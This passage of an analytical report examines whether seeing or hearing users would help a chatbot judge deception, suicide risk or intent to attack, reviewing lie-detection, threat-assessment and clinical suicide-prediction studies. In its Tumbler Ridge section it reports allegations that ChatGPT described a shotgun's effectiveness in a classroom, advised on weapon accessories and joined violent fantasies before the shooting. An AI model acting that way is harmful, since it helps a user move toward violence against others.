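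Levine objects that judges in laboratory studies know almost nothing about the situation. Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) quotes him as saying that useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75%. In one study he cites, students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus, where they could compare what the speaker said with what they already knew.

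People also report using context to catch lies in daily life. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) asked 70 students how lies can be detected, then how they had detected lies themselves. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, 19% mentioned context in their first answer and 73% did in their second. Context included physical evidence, reports from other people, confessions and conflicts with what the student already knew. Even in the second answer, more students (81%) mentioned behaviour. Students could only describe lies they had discovered, so the study doesn't measure how many they missed.

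Interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding also help detect lies. Loconte and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71% for these interviews, against 56% for standard ones. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions in text, but researchers would have to test whether these techniques work when the person has time to compose an answer.

### Language models as judges of honesty

Language models read emotion in stories at least as well as students do, but they have not shown similar skill at detecting lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, trial testimony and denials of cheating. For some judgements, the models could consult publications on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgements, they were right about 54.5% of the time with this help and 54.6% without it. The choice of theory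 did change how often they judged statements truthful, from 32% with one theory to 88% with another.

Access to recordings did not make an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reliable at detecting lies. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), its best accuracy was 57.7% when judging people from audio or from audio and video. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the twelve experiments the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It judged most statements to be lies, so its high score on lies is no evidence of skill.

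Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared channels more directly. One of their datasets contained 320 videos of people describing others they liked or disliked, and half of the videos were truthful. GPT-4o was right 55.7% of the time when given the transcripts. Two models that could process video scored about 50% from the picture alone, and neither scored above 53% when the transcript was added.

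The other set of videos, 121 clips from real trials, provides the best evidence for a camera. A small classifier trained on the picture alone reached 82%, while one of the same design trained on transcripts reached 64%. Miah and colleagues think the first classifier picked up fleeting expressions and movements that general-purpose models missed. In one clip, one such model described a woman as having "minimal hand gestures" when human annotators had recorded complex ones.

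But the labels for who had lied in this dataset came from trial verdicts, which may have been influenced by how the speakers looked and sounded. The classifier may therefore partly have learned who makes a bad impression in court. Some speakers also appeared in several clips, which can let a classifier recognise people instead of lies unless each person's clips are all in the training data or all in the test data. On the videos about friends and acquaintances, the ranking reversed, with 54% for the picture and 64% for the transcript.

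Programs trained to detect particular kinds of lie do better than general-purpose models. Loconte and colleagues combined results for 3,653 programs that judged text and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, which newer language models had not raised. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and fake reviews were the most common subject. Programs were less accurate when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. A program trained on hotel reviews that people were paid to invent may therefore be poor at judging whether a user who types "I'm safe now" is telling the truth.

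Newer models may find patterns that earlier ones missed. But a judge also needs facts to check the statement against, and a more capable model does not necessarily have them.

### One question from four people

Many dangerous requests contain no lie. Suppose four people each type, "How much of this medicine would kill someone?" One is a nurse checking a prescription, one is a novelist, one is a parent whose child may have swallowed some tablets, and one is thinking of suicide.

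| Who is asking | Facts that would reveal the purpose | How they might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Their job, the patient's prescription, where they are | Calm |
| Novelist | The manuscript, earlier questions about the plot | Calm |
| Parent | The child's age, the missing tablets, when it happened | Distressed |
| Person in danger | Earlier attempts, recent events, whether they have the medicine | Distressed or calm |

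If all four are equally likely to be asking, the probability that the sender is suicidal is 25%. If the parent always sounds distressed, the suicidal person does half the time, and the other two never do, hearing distress raises that probability to only 33%, because the frightened parent is the more likely source. A calm voice lowers it to 20%. The voice is good evidence that somebody is distressed, but weak evidence of why they want the answer.

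Role, history and access to the medicine would distinguish the parent, the suicidal person, the nurse and the novelist much better than tone of voice would. A camera might happen to show a hospital ward or an open packet, but that evidence would come from the setting rather than the face, and earlier messages could supply the same facts. The system could also ask whether anyone has taken the medicine. That question is urgent for the parent, may be urgent for the suicidal person, and would take the nurse and the novelist a few seconds to answer.

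The answers may be false, and a system usually can't check whether someone is a nurse. The lie-detection results suggest that hearing the person make the claim would help very little. An employer's records would show whether the claim is true, but obtaining them just to check one answer would be a serious intrusion.

### Warnings before an attack

Threat assessors judge whether somebody is moving towards violence. They look less at demeanour than at what the person has been saying and doing. In *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment*, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues (2012) list eight kinds of warning behaviour, including preparing for an attack, becoming fixated on a person or cause, threatening the target directly, and "leakage", which means telling a third party about the intention to do harm.

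Leakage, in which attackers reveal their intent beforehand, is common. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks for the *Safe School Initiative* (2002) and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning something. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their target. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Jillian Peterson and colleagues, 2021) found that 79 of 170 perpetrators in the United States had communicated their intent beforehand. Such warnings consist mainly of words, so a text channel can carry them if the person chooses to write them there.

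These studies start from people who attacked, so they can't show how many others say similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose ten of a million chatbot users are planning an attack, and five of those ten write about it. If one in a thousand of the other users writes something similar, out of anger or for a story, a system that flags such messages will flag about 1,005 people. Only five of them, or 0.5%, will be planning an attack. To find those five, a reviewer would need to know who has a weapon, a target, a date or a history of violence.

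In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. The company banned the account and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided against it because it saw no sign of credible or imminent planning, which was its threshold for a referral. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed its decision after the attack.

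The reviewers had the user's words but not the records that local authorities held, and police did not have the flagged conversations. Police said after the shooting that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their lawful owner. Global News also ran the headline *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. A reviewer who knew about the police visits and the guns would have had better grounds for judging the risk, even without hearing the user speak.

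The public record of those conversations is incomplete. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The magazine did not describe its sources. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covers a later allegation that the chatbot gave advice on weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If these accounts are right, the text itself contained strong evidence of danger. But they don't establish which messages the reviewers had seen in June 2025, and OpenAI said it found the shooter's second account only after the attack.

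OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have referred the first account to police under its revised rules, which lower the threshold for acting on written evidence. A referral would have given police a chance to connect the conversations with what they knew about the household, but under the new rules the company will also refer more people who were angry or writing fiction.

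## Clinical studies of face, movement and voice in suicidal people

Research on lying leaves open whether a suicidal person's face or voice shows what their words leave out. Psychiatrists have long worked as if it does. When they assess a patient they carry out a mental status examination, a structured description of how the person looks, moves, talks and thinks. A transcript would keep the patient's account of their mood, any plans they mention and the way one thought follows another. It would lose most of the following:

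| Heading | What a clinician might note | What could reach a text-only reader |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Neglected clothes, weight loss, a fresh injury, signs of drinking | Only what the person mentions |
| Movement | Pacing and hand-wringing, or long stillness and slow gestures | Perhaps slow replies, which have many other causes |
| Eye contact | Looking down or away, or staring | Nothing |
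| Speech | Quiet, flat and halting, or fast and hard to interrupt | Wording and length, without the sound |
| Affect (the emotion a person shows) | A blank face, or an expression that doesn't fit the words | The words alone |

Clinicians pay particular attention when a patient's expression doesn't match their words, as when a patient smiles while describing a plan to die. For *Psychiatrists’ experiences of suicide assessment*, Waern, Kaiser and Salander Renberg (2016) interviewed 15 psychiatrists about how they assess suicidal patients. The psychiatrists often mentioned emotional contact with the patient and the patient's credibility, and both impressions depend partly on sight and hearing.

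But a blank face or slow speech may be a sign of mental illness, and most people with that illness will never attempt suicide. Hassan, McCabe and Priebe reviewed 16 studies of recorded psychiatric consultations and reported that both depression and schizophrenia impair patients' nonverbal communication. A sign helps in judging risk only if it distinguishes patients who will harm themselves from others who are just as ill.

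### Three minutes of a suicide interview

Many people who die by suicide denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, so researchers have looked for signs that don't depend on a truthful answer. Gratch, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment*, looked for them in video calls with 66 people aged 18 to 26, recruited through social media advertisements. Half had shown suicidal behaviour in the past year, which could mean an attempt, an interrupted or abandoned attempt, or preparation for one. Only five of these 33 had made an actual attempt that year. The other 33 had never had suicidal thoughts.

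Trained interviewers asked the questions in the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set about wishes to be dead, suicidal thoughts, plans and past acts. Participants believed the recordings were for training and for checking their answers. The free program PyAFAR then analysed the interviewer's and the participant's faces, frame by frame, in the first three minutes of each recording. It measured movements of the eyebrows, cheeks and corners of the mouth, how fast the eyes and mouth opened and closed, and how fast the head nodded, turned and tilted.

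The researchers had predicted that suicidal participants would move their eyebrows and mouth corners more and their heads less, but none of these differences appeared. The suicidal participants did open and close their eyes and mouths faster. The interviewers' behaviour differed in more ways. They smiled in about 2.5% of frames with suicidal participants and 5.1% with the others. With suicidal participants, they also moved their heads less and opened and closed their eyes faster.

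Gratch and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. They trained it on everyone except one participant, tested it on that participant, and repeated this for each participant.

| What the classifier received | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's face and head | 59% | 76% | 68% |
| Interviewer's face and head | 81% | 73% | 77% |
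| Depression questionnaire | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Questionnaire plus selected measures from both people | 88% | 85% | 86% |

The interviewers' behaviour identified 81% of the suicidal participants, while the participants' own behaviour identified 59%. A chatbot has no human interviewer to film, so a camera on its user would supply only the equivalent of the participants' behaviour, which was the least accurate source in the table.

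The depression questionnaire was more accurate overall than either person's face. It has 16 multiple-choice items, and the researchers left out the one about suicide. A text-only system could ask the other 15. If 1 person in 100 had shown suicidal behaviour in the past year, only about 5% of the people the questionnaire flagged would be in that group, compared with only about 2% of those flagged from their own faces.

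Adding selected nonverbal measures to the questionnaire raised the number of correct classifications from 52 to 56 out of 65 (one interviewer's recording was missing). That gain could be due to chance. Even if the extra measures corrected four mistakes and caused none, a result that one-sided is as likely as four tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the cutoff for classifying someone as suicidal, improved more, from 0.78 to 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen suicidal person than to a randomly chosen non-suicidal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

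That improvement is probably too large, because the researchers chose the classifier's nonverbal measures using data from the same people they then tested it on. They compared the groups, with everyone included, and kept the measures that differed significantly. Some measures will differ between two small groups by luck, and this procedure favours them. To avoid this, the researchers would have had to repeat the selection for each test without the person being tested, or use a new sample.

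The figures of 81% and 59% don't have this fault, since they come from classifiers given all 13 measures. But the gap between them depends on the classifier's cutoff for labelling someone suicidal. When given only the significant measures, the classifier had the same AUC (0.84) and overall accuracy (71%) with the interviewers' behaviour as with the participants'. It still identified more suicidal people from the interviewers' behaviour, but it also produced more false alarms.

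### What the faces may have been showing

The interviewers could hear the answers to the Columbia questions, which ask directly about wanting to be dead, and most people stop smiling when someone says yes. Gratch and colleagues explain the stiller heads similarly, suggesting that interviewers stiffened as they learned about a participant's past. If so, much of the information in the interviewer's face was already in the participant's words, where a system could read it directly. A classifier working from a transcript of the same three minutes could have tested this, but the study did not include one.

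Some of the difference in participants' mouth measurements may have a similar cause. Someone who answers yes may talk for longer than someone who answers no to every question, because they have more to explain. Talking moves the mouth, and the measurements covered the whole three minutes, including speech.

The suicidal participants were also open about their history, since the researchers had sorted people into groups by their answers to an online version of the same questions. On a separate questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, where the clinical threshold is 41, the suicidal group averaged 70 and the others 10. Telling these groups apart does not show that a program can recognise a suicidal person who denies being suicidal, or pick out the suicidal people among patients who are all depressed.

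Gender may also explain part of the result. The non-suicidal group included 26 women and the suicidal group 13. Interviewers may smile differently at women and men, and female and male participants may differ in their facial expressions.

To check the software's accuracy, the researchers compared its marks with those of certified human coders for every tenth of a second in 26 of the videos. Agreement on when an expression was present, on a scale where 0 means never and 1 means always, was 0.22 for smiles, 0.12 for raised cheeks, 0.02 for lowered brows and 0 for lowered mouth corners. Agreement on when these expressions were absent was above 0.9. Faces are at rest most of the time, so a score that combined both kinds of agreement looked good, and the researchers used that score to decide which expressions to keep.

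A classifier can separate two groups with a badly labelled measure, as long as the measure differs between them. But an interviewer's smiles are hard to interpret when the software and trained observers mostly disagreed about when they happened. The software's errors may also explain why the predicted differences in the participants' faces didn't appear. The predictions came partly from hand coding of an overlapping part of the same interviews, so the software may have missed what the human coders saw. The differences found by hand coding may also have been due to chance.

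Three months later, 28 of the 33 suicidal participants completed a follow-up survey. Eight reported suicidal behaviour since the interview. Four had made preparations, three had broken off an attempt, and one had been interrupted during an attempt. The interviewers had smiled more with these eight than with the rest (p = .02), and more with people who later reported more severe suicidal thoughts (a correlation of .38, p = .04). The participants' eye and mouth movements predicted neither outcome. The interviewers had also rated each person's risk from 1 to 5 straight after the call, and these ratings had almost no correlation with later suicidal thoughts (−.04).

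Gratch and colleagues conclude that neither the interviewers nor the participants seemed consciously aware of the risk, but their data don't support this for the participants. Participants' own reports of suicidal thoughts at the first interview had a correlation of .33 with their later suicidal thoughts (p = .09), about as strong as the correlation for the interviewers' smiles. With only 28 people, two correlations this similar can fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold by chance.

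The results for smiling also point in opposite directions. Interviewers smiled less with the suicidal group than with the non-suicidal group, but within the suicidal group, more smiling by the interviewer went with a worse outcome. Gratch and colleagues suggest that these were strained smiles covering distress. That is possible, but anyone using interviewers' smiles as a warning sign would still have to know whether to look for fewer smiles or more. The researchers describe the follow-up as exploratory and warn that the sample was small. They also tested several behaviours against two outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Participants who reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour received a safety plan before the call ended, and this may have changed what they did later.

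### The psychiatrist in Geneva

The idea that clinicians react to danger without knowing it comes from an older study at Geneva University Hospital. In *Doctor's and Patients' Facial Expressions and Suicide Reattempt Risk Assessment*, Archinard, Haynal-Reymond and Heller describe a psychiatrist's filmed interviews with 59 patients who had attempted suicide. She had not seen their files, and after each interview she rated the patient's risk on a four-point scale. Eleven patients made another attempt within 24 months, and the researchers compared them with 11 of the 48 who did not.

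*Predicting suicide risk from patients' and therapists' facial expressions* (Haynal, 2002) describes a study of a psychiatrist and 22 patients who had attempted suicide. The psychiatrist's face was more active with the patients who later made another attempt. Those patients also moved their mouths more when they weren't speaking, and looked down more. Differences in the psychiatrist's facial behaviour correctly classified 82–91% of the patients, while her written predictions were right for 23%.

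In some ways this test was harder than the one Gratch and colleagues set. Every patient had recently attempted suicide, and the researchers matched the two groups for age, gender and number of earlier attempts. The outcome had also not happened yet, so the psychiatrist could not have been reacting to an account of it.

But the contrast between the psychiatrist's face and her judgement is probably exaggerated. The percentages rest on one psychiatrist and 22 patients, and the researchers tested their classification on the same patients they had used to find the differences. With many facial movements to choose from, some combination will separate two groups of 11 quite well by chance. The 23% score for her predictions is also strangely low, since guessing between two equal groups would be right about half the time, and reversing her predictions would have worked well. This may be partly due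 to how the researchers converted a four-point scale into right and wrong answers, and partly to extra help for the patients she rated as high risk.

Gratch and colleagues present their follow-up as the first replication of the Geneva finding. In both studies, the interviewer's face was associated with later behaviour, but the interviewer's rating was not. However, the Geneva psychiatrist's face was more active overall with the patients at greater risk, while the interviewers in the later study smiled less and moved their heads less with the suicidal group. Activity around the eyes increased in both studies. Gratch and colleagues also report that chin-raising was the patients' most telling expression in Geneva, but they could not test this because their software and the human coders agreed too little on when it occurred.

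In *Distinctive emotional responses of clinicians to suicide-attempting patients*, Yaseen, Briggs and colleagues (2013) asked clinicians how they had felt about a patient at their last meeting before the patient's suicide attempt or death. The clinicians already knew the outcome when they answered, which probably affected how they remembered their feelings.

None of these studies separates clinicians' reactions to a patient's manner from their reactions to the patient's words. Researchers could do so by filming clinicians while they read typed answers from patients they had never seen. If the clinicians' facial expressions still differed between patients who later attempted suicide and those who did not, the information would have been in the text.

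### Changes in the voice

A microphone is easier to add to a chatbot than a camera, and the channel experiments suggest it would help more. Depression can affect the muscles and timing of speech, and researchers have looked for similar changes in people at risk of suicide. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 of these studies, published between 2000 and 2024.

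Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds in the throat vibrate. A narrow pitch range makes speech sound monotonous. Jitter is the small irregularity between one vibration and the next, which can make a voice sound rough. Breathiness comes from air escaping when the folds don't close fully. Researchers also measure loudness, pause length and how sound energy is spread across high and low frequencies.

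Marie and colleagues conclude that the voices of people at risk consistently differ from those of other people. But the direction of the difference often changes from study to study:

| Measure | Results in people at risk, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Average pitch | Lower in one study when people read aloud (214 against 236 hertz); higher in two studies of adolescents (214 against 182, and 221 against 151) |
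| Jitter | Higher in two studies; lower in one of the studies of adolescents |
| Breathiness | Greater in several studies |
| Variation in loudness | Smaller in a study of US veterans |
| Timing | Longer stretches of voiced sound than in depressed patients, but with no test of significance |

Average pitch depends heavily on age and sex, so an uneven mix of boys and girls could produce a large difference in pitch between small groups. The vocal signs of suicide risk may also differ by sex. In one study, men at risk sounded more agitated, while women at risk sounded less expressive. If so, a program that learned a single rule for everyone would misread many people.

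Half the studies had 67 participants or fewer, and the smallest had 16. Researchers at Vanderbilt University contributed to 13 of the 33 studies, and 24 had English-speaking participants. "At risk" could mean that a person had suicidal thoughts, had once attempted suicide, had a high score on a scale or had worried a clinician, so researchers were not all trying to detect the same thing. Few studies followed people over time. In one that did, the AUC was 0.67 over the first two months and 0.56, barely above chance, between the second and fourth months.

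Depression is the most serious confound. Lower pitch, more jitter and slower speech also occur in depressed people who aren't suicidal. When a study compares suicidal patients with healthy volunteers, a program can do well just by detecting depression, which a questionnaire can do without a recording. In one study, jitter combined with the spread of energy across frequencies separated people at risk from healthy people with 85% accuracy, but from depressed people with only 75% accuracy. Marie and colleagues put accuracy at around 60% in some of these harder comparisons.

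Most of the studies did not report whether participants were taking medication, and few recorded alcohol, caffeine or other drug use. Some psychiatric drugs slur speech and dry the mouth. People at risk are more likely to be taking them, so a program may learn to recognise the drugs' effects rather than suicide risk. In one early study, the program misclassified medicated patients no more often than others, which is mildly reassuring.

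Recording conditions can also distort a program's results. One team corrected for differences in the recording environment and found that accuracy fell. The correction may have removed useful sound, or the program may have been telling the groups apart by their rooms or microphones. Two studies of helpline callers reported AUCs of 0.97 and 0.985, while four other studies reported 0.62 to 0.78. Marie and colleagues suggest that voice measures may work better when callers are very distressed. If so, the programs may have learned to detect distress, and their scores should not be read as probabilities of suicide.

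Reading a set passage aloud generally gave more reliable results than spontaneous speech, because everyone says the same words and only the voice varies. A chatbot would normally hear spontaneous speech, through whatever microphone the user owns. Programs that combine voice with words usually do better than programs that use voice alone, and adding facts about the person may help further. In one study of 20 people, accuracy averaged across the two groups rose from 66% to 94% when the program also received information that could be typed, such as earlier suicide attempts, access to firearms and depression scores. The sample was tiny, however, and clinicians use some of these facts to decide who is at risk.

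### How well clinicians predict suicide face to face

The evidence suggests that clinicians who can see and hear a patient mostly can't tell who will attempt suicide, so a text-only system may not be at a serious disadvantage in this task. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, by Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, combined eight evaluations with 22,499 predictions, made mainly in emergency departments and without formal scales. Clinicians' sensitivity was 31%, meaning they missed about seven in ten of the patients who went on to harm themselves, and their specificity was 85%. Of the patients they classed as high risk, 22% went on to harm themselves, compared with about 14% of all patients.

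Treatment may have prevented some of the self-harm that clinicians predicted, but Woodford and colleagues found that even the most effective therapies lowered repeat self-harm by only about 10 percentage points. Adding those 10 points back would raise the 22% to about a third. Sensitivity estimates ranged from 12% to 85% across evaluations. The highest came from a study that combined medium and high risk and so flagged two thirds of its cases.

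Clinicians who know their patients better may do somewhat better. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted which of 131 patients would injure themselves after treatment for self-injury. Their predictions had a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 52% and an AUC of 0.65. They were right about 61% of the patients they flagged, largely because about half of those followed up injured themselves.

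Lists of risk factors do no better. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over that time. In a plain-language account, Franklin and Ribeiro write that no known risk factor predicts with much more than 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time over an average of nearly ten years, whereas a clinician combines many factors and is usually worried about the next few days.

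Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, examined 37 studies that combined several factors. According to a summary by Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) in *Suicide risk assessment*, 5.5% of patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the others. Still, about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the suicides were among patients outside the high-risk groups.

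Predicting over a shorter period produces more false alarms per correct prediction, because fewer people die in a week than in a year. Teismann and colleagues took the accuracy that Large and colleagues had found and applied it to patients just discharged from psychiatric hospital, when suicide risk is unusually high. They calculated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide over a year, 660 over a week and roughly 4,600 over a day. The same calculation gives nearly 600 over a week for the classifier that Gratch and colleagues based on interviewers' faces. That classifier was trained to recognise past suicidal behaviour and would probably do worse at predicting deaths, so the real number of false alarms is probably higher.

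Patients' statements about suicide are also weak evidence of whether they will die by it. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, studied 1,000 referrals to general adult psychiatry. Suicidal thoughts were present in 76.4% of the emergency cases and were only very weakly associated with suicide. A chatbot that predicted suicide whenever a user mentioned suicidal thoughts would nearly always be wrong, though the user may still need help.

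Researchers have proposed a diagnosis called suicide crisis syndrome, an acute state in which a person feels trapped, agitated and overwhelmed. According to a review titled *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, it predicts suicidal behaviour over the next four to eight weeks better than standard risk factors alone. Many of the studies measured it by questionnaire, so a text channel could carry much of the evidence, including the person's own report of agitation. Teismann and colleagues accept that such measures may help identify groups at higher risk, but think none predicts well enough to decide an individual patient's care. Under England's guideline on self-harm, clinicians should not use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

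Clinicians' poor record doesn't prove that faces and voices contain no further information. People may fail to notice it or may give it the wrong weight. But one large study does show how much a clinician's judgement, formed in person, adds to answers given on a screen. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report*, followed patients who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. The treating clinician estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide, and 1,818 patients answered questions on a tablet. The researchers then tested how well each source, alone or combined, predicted attempts:

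| Source | AUC at 1 month | AUC at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's answers on the tablet | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Tablet and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The clinician's judgement added almost nothing once the model had the patient's answers. Patients spent about 25 minutes on a structured questionnaire of 67 to 97 questions and two reaction-time tests, which is far more than most people would tell a chatbot unprompted. But a model given only 20 of the answers, plus medical records, did as well at one month as one given all of them.

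The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians because the researchers had asked them how likely an attempt would be if the patient went untreated, and many patients presumably received treatment. Each follow-up survey was also missing responses from about a third or more of the patients, although the researchers adjusted for this and checked medical records.

The study also left out patients who were too intoxicated, psychotic or cognitively impaired to take part. A clinician can often recognise these states within seconds of entering the room, but someone in one of them may be unable to type a usable answer.

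## What people type that they do not say

The patients in the Boston emergency department may have told the tablet things they kept from the clinician. The channel experiments could not have detected this difference, because they gave every judge the same words and varied only what came with them. In a real conversation, people decide what to say based on who is watching and listening, so they may have fewer reasons to hide things over text.

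### Denials before a suicide

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the hospital charts of 76 patients who had killed themselves in hospital or soon after leaving it. The charts of 50 recorded what they had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, and 39 of those 50 (78%) had denied having any. Staff wrote the notes before the suicides, so hindsight didn't affect them. *Psychiatric News* reported the 78% as if it covered all 76 patients. If the other 26 patients had all admitted to suicidal thoughts, the share would fall to 51%. But Berman's *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* found a similar pattern among 157 people who died by suicide, two thirds of whom had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked.

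These studies began with people who had died by suicide, so they can't show whether a denial makes suicide more or less likely. Many patients who survive also deny suicidal thoughts, and Busch and colleagues had no comparison group. Busch and colleagues did find that 60 of the 76 patients had shown severe anxiety or agitation in their last week. One paced all evening and wrung their hands while denying any thought of suicide. Someone reading only typed denials would have missed the pacing, though other patients on those wards may have been pacing too.

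*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that did include survivors. The studies covered nearly 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Expressing suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% for later suicide, meaning that about six in ten of those who died had expressed none when assessed. Sensitivity was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients and 22% in other groups, such as primary care patients and soldiers, who probably resemble chatbot users more closely. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 0 to 97%.

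Not all of the six in ten were hiding suicidal thoughts. Many studies assessed people years before they died, and McHugh and colleagues think those who had expressed no suicidal thoughts probably developed them later. Some of the denials in the hospital charts may also have been true at the time, since the patients' condition often changed within the week. Among people outside psychiatric settings who did express suicidal thoughts, only 0.3% later died by suicide.

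*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of self-harm on a depression questionnaire. Many said they had answered truthfully. About a third had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several said they had not planned it. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or being sent to hospital. One said, "I just didn't want anybody to freak out." Another wanted her clinicians to feel that they were helping her.

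Most of these motives depend on what another person would think, feel or do. These patients had concealed their thoughts even on a written questionnaire, which they expected a clinician to read and act on. Someone typing to a chatbot has no clinician to disappoint, but if they expect the chatbot to alert the police or their family, they have the same reason to keep quiet.

### Confiding in computers

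Psychiatrists began testing computer interviews about suicide in the early 1970s. Time's *A computer may know* describes a program that interviewed hundreds of depressed patients. The psychiatrist John Greist and his colleague David Gustafson developed it at the University of Wisconsin, and in 72 cases they compared its predictions with those of therapists who had interviewed patients face to face. The program identified the three patients who attempted suicide, but three is far too few to establish its accuracy.

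In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts had 102 patients admitted to hospital for self-harm answer questions from a computer and then from a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. According to a later review, *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*, the data suggest that patients would confide things to the computer that they might not tell the clinician. But some of the computer's advantage may have come from consistent questioning rather than greater candour. The computer asked everyone the same questions, while the patient's personality affected how the psychiatrist saw their symptoms.

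*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments on disclosure from 1969 to 1994, covering many topics besides suicide. People disclosed more to a computer than to a face-to-face interviewer, with a d (the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at the computer disclosed more than about 73% of those who faced an interviewer. The computer's advantage over a paper form was only 0.20, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper also does.

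The effect was larger for sensitive questions (0.35, compared with 0.16 for others), and larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. It also shrank, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to significantly less in studies from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler suggest that this happened because people had become more familiar with computers, or because computer forms had come to look more like paper tests.

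A larger meta-analysis confirms that using a computer adds little to what people disclose. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) compared computer and paper questionnaires in 48 samples with about 125,000 participants. The overall ratio was 1.19, so if 10% of people admitted to something on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer. For a group of topics that included physical abuse, sexual abuse and suicide plans or attempts, the ratio was 1.07 and not statistically significant. The meta-analysis excluded studies of patients with severe mental illness, so the result may not apply to the people most at risk.

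### Whether people think someone is watching

An interviewer can inhibit people by being in the room or by judging their answers. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), tried to isolate the fear of being judged. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked about topics such as sleep and responded with nods and sympathetic remarks. The researchers told half the participants that a computer controlled her, and told the others that a person in another room was watching, listening and choosing what she said. Separately, they varied whether a person or a program actually controlled her.

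The results depended on who participants believed was in control, not on who actually was. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of making a bad impression, averaging 16.5 points against 18.6 (p = .03). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that measures how much people try to look good (p = .05). One participant who believed that people were listening complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

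The effects were modest. The paper gives d as 0.75 for fear of a bad impression, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers dropped 85 of the 239 participants, mostly for not believing what they were told about who was in control. Leaving out these sceptics could have exaggerated the difference. The questionnaires measured how guarded people felt rather than what they revealed. USC Today, announcing a journal article on the research, reported that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing.

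Recent experiments with chatbots have not consistently found the same pattern. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, 373 people each talked to a person face to face, to a person through a computer, or to a chatbot. On one measure, the three groups did not differ significantly before adjustment for age and gender (p = .197), and the face-to-face group had the highest average. The comparison between typing to a person and typing to a chatbot was also less clear because many people typing to a person thought they were talking to a machine.

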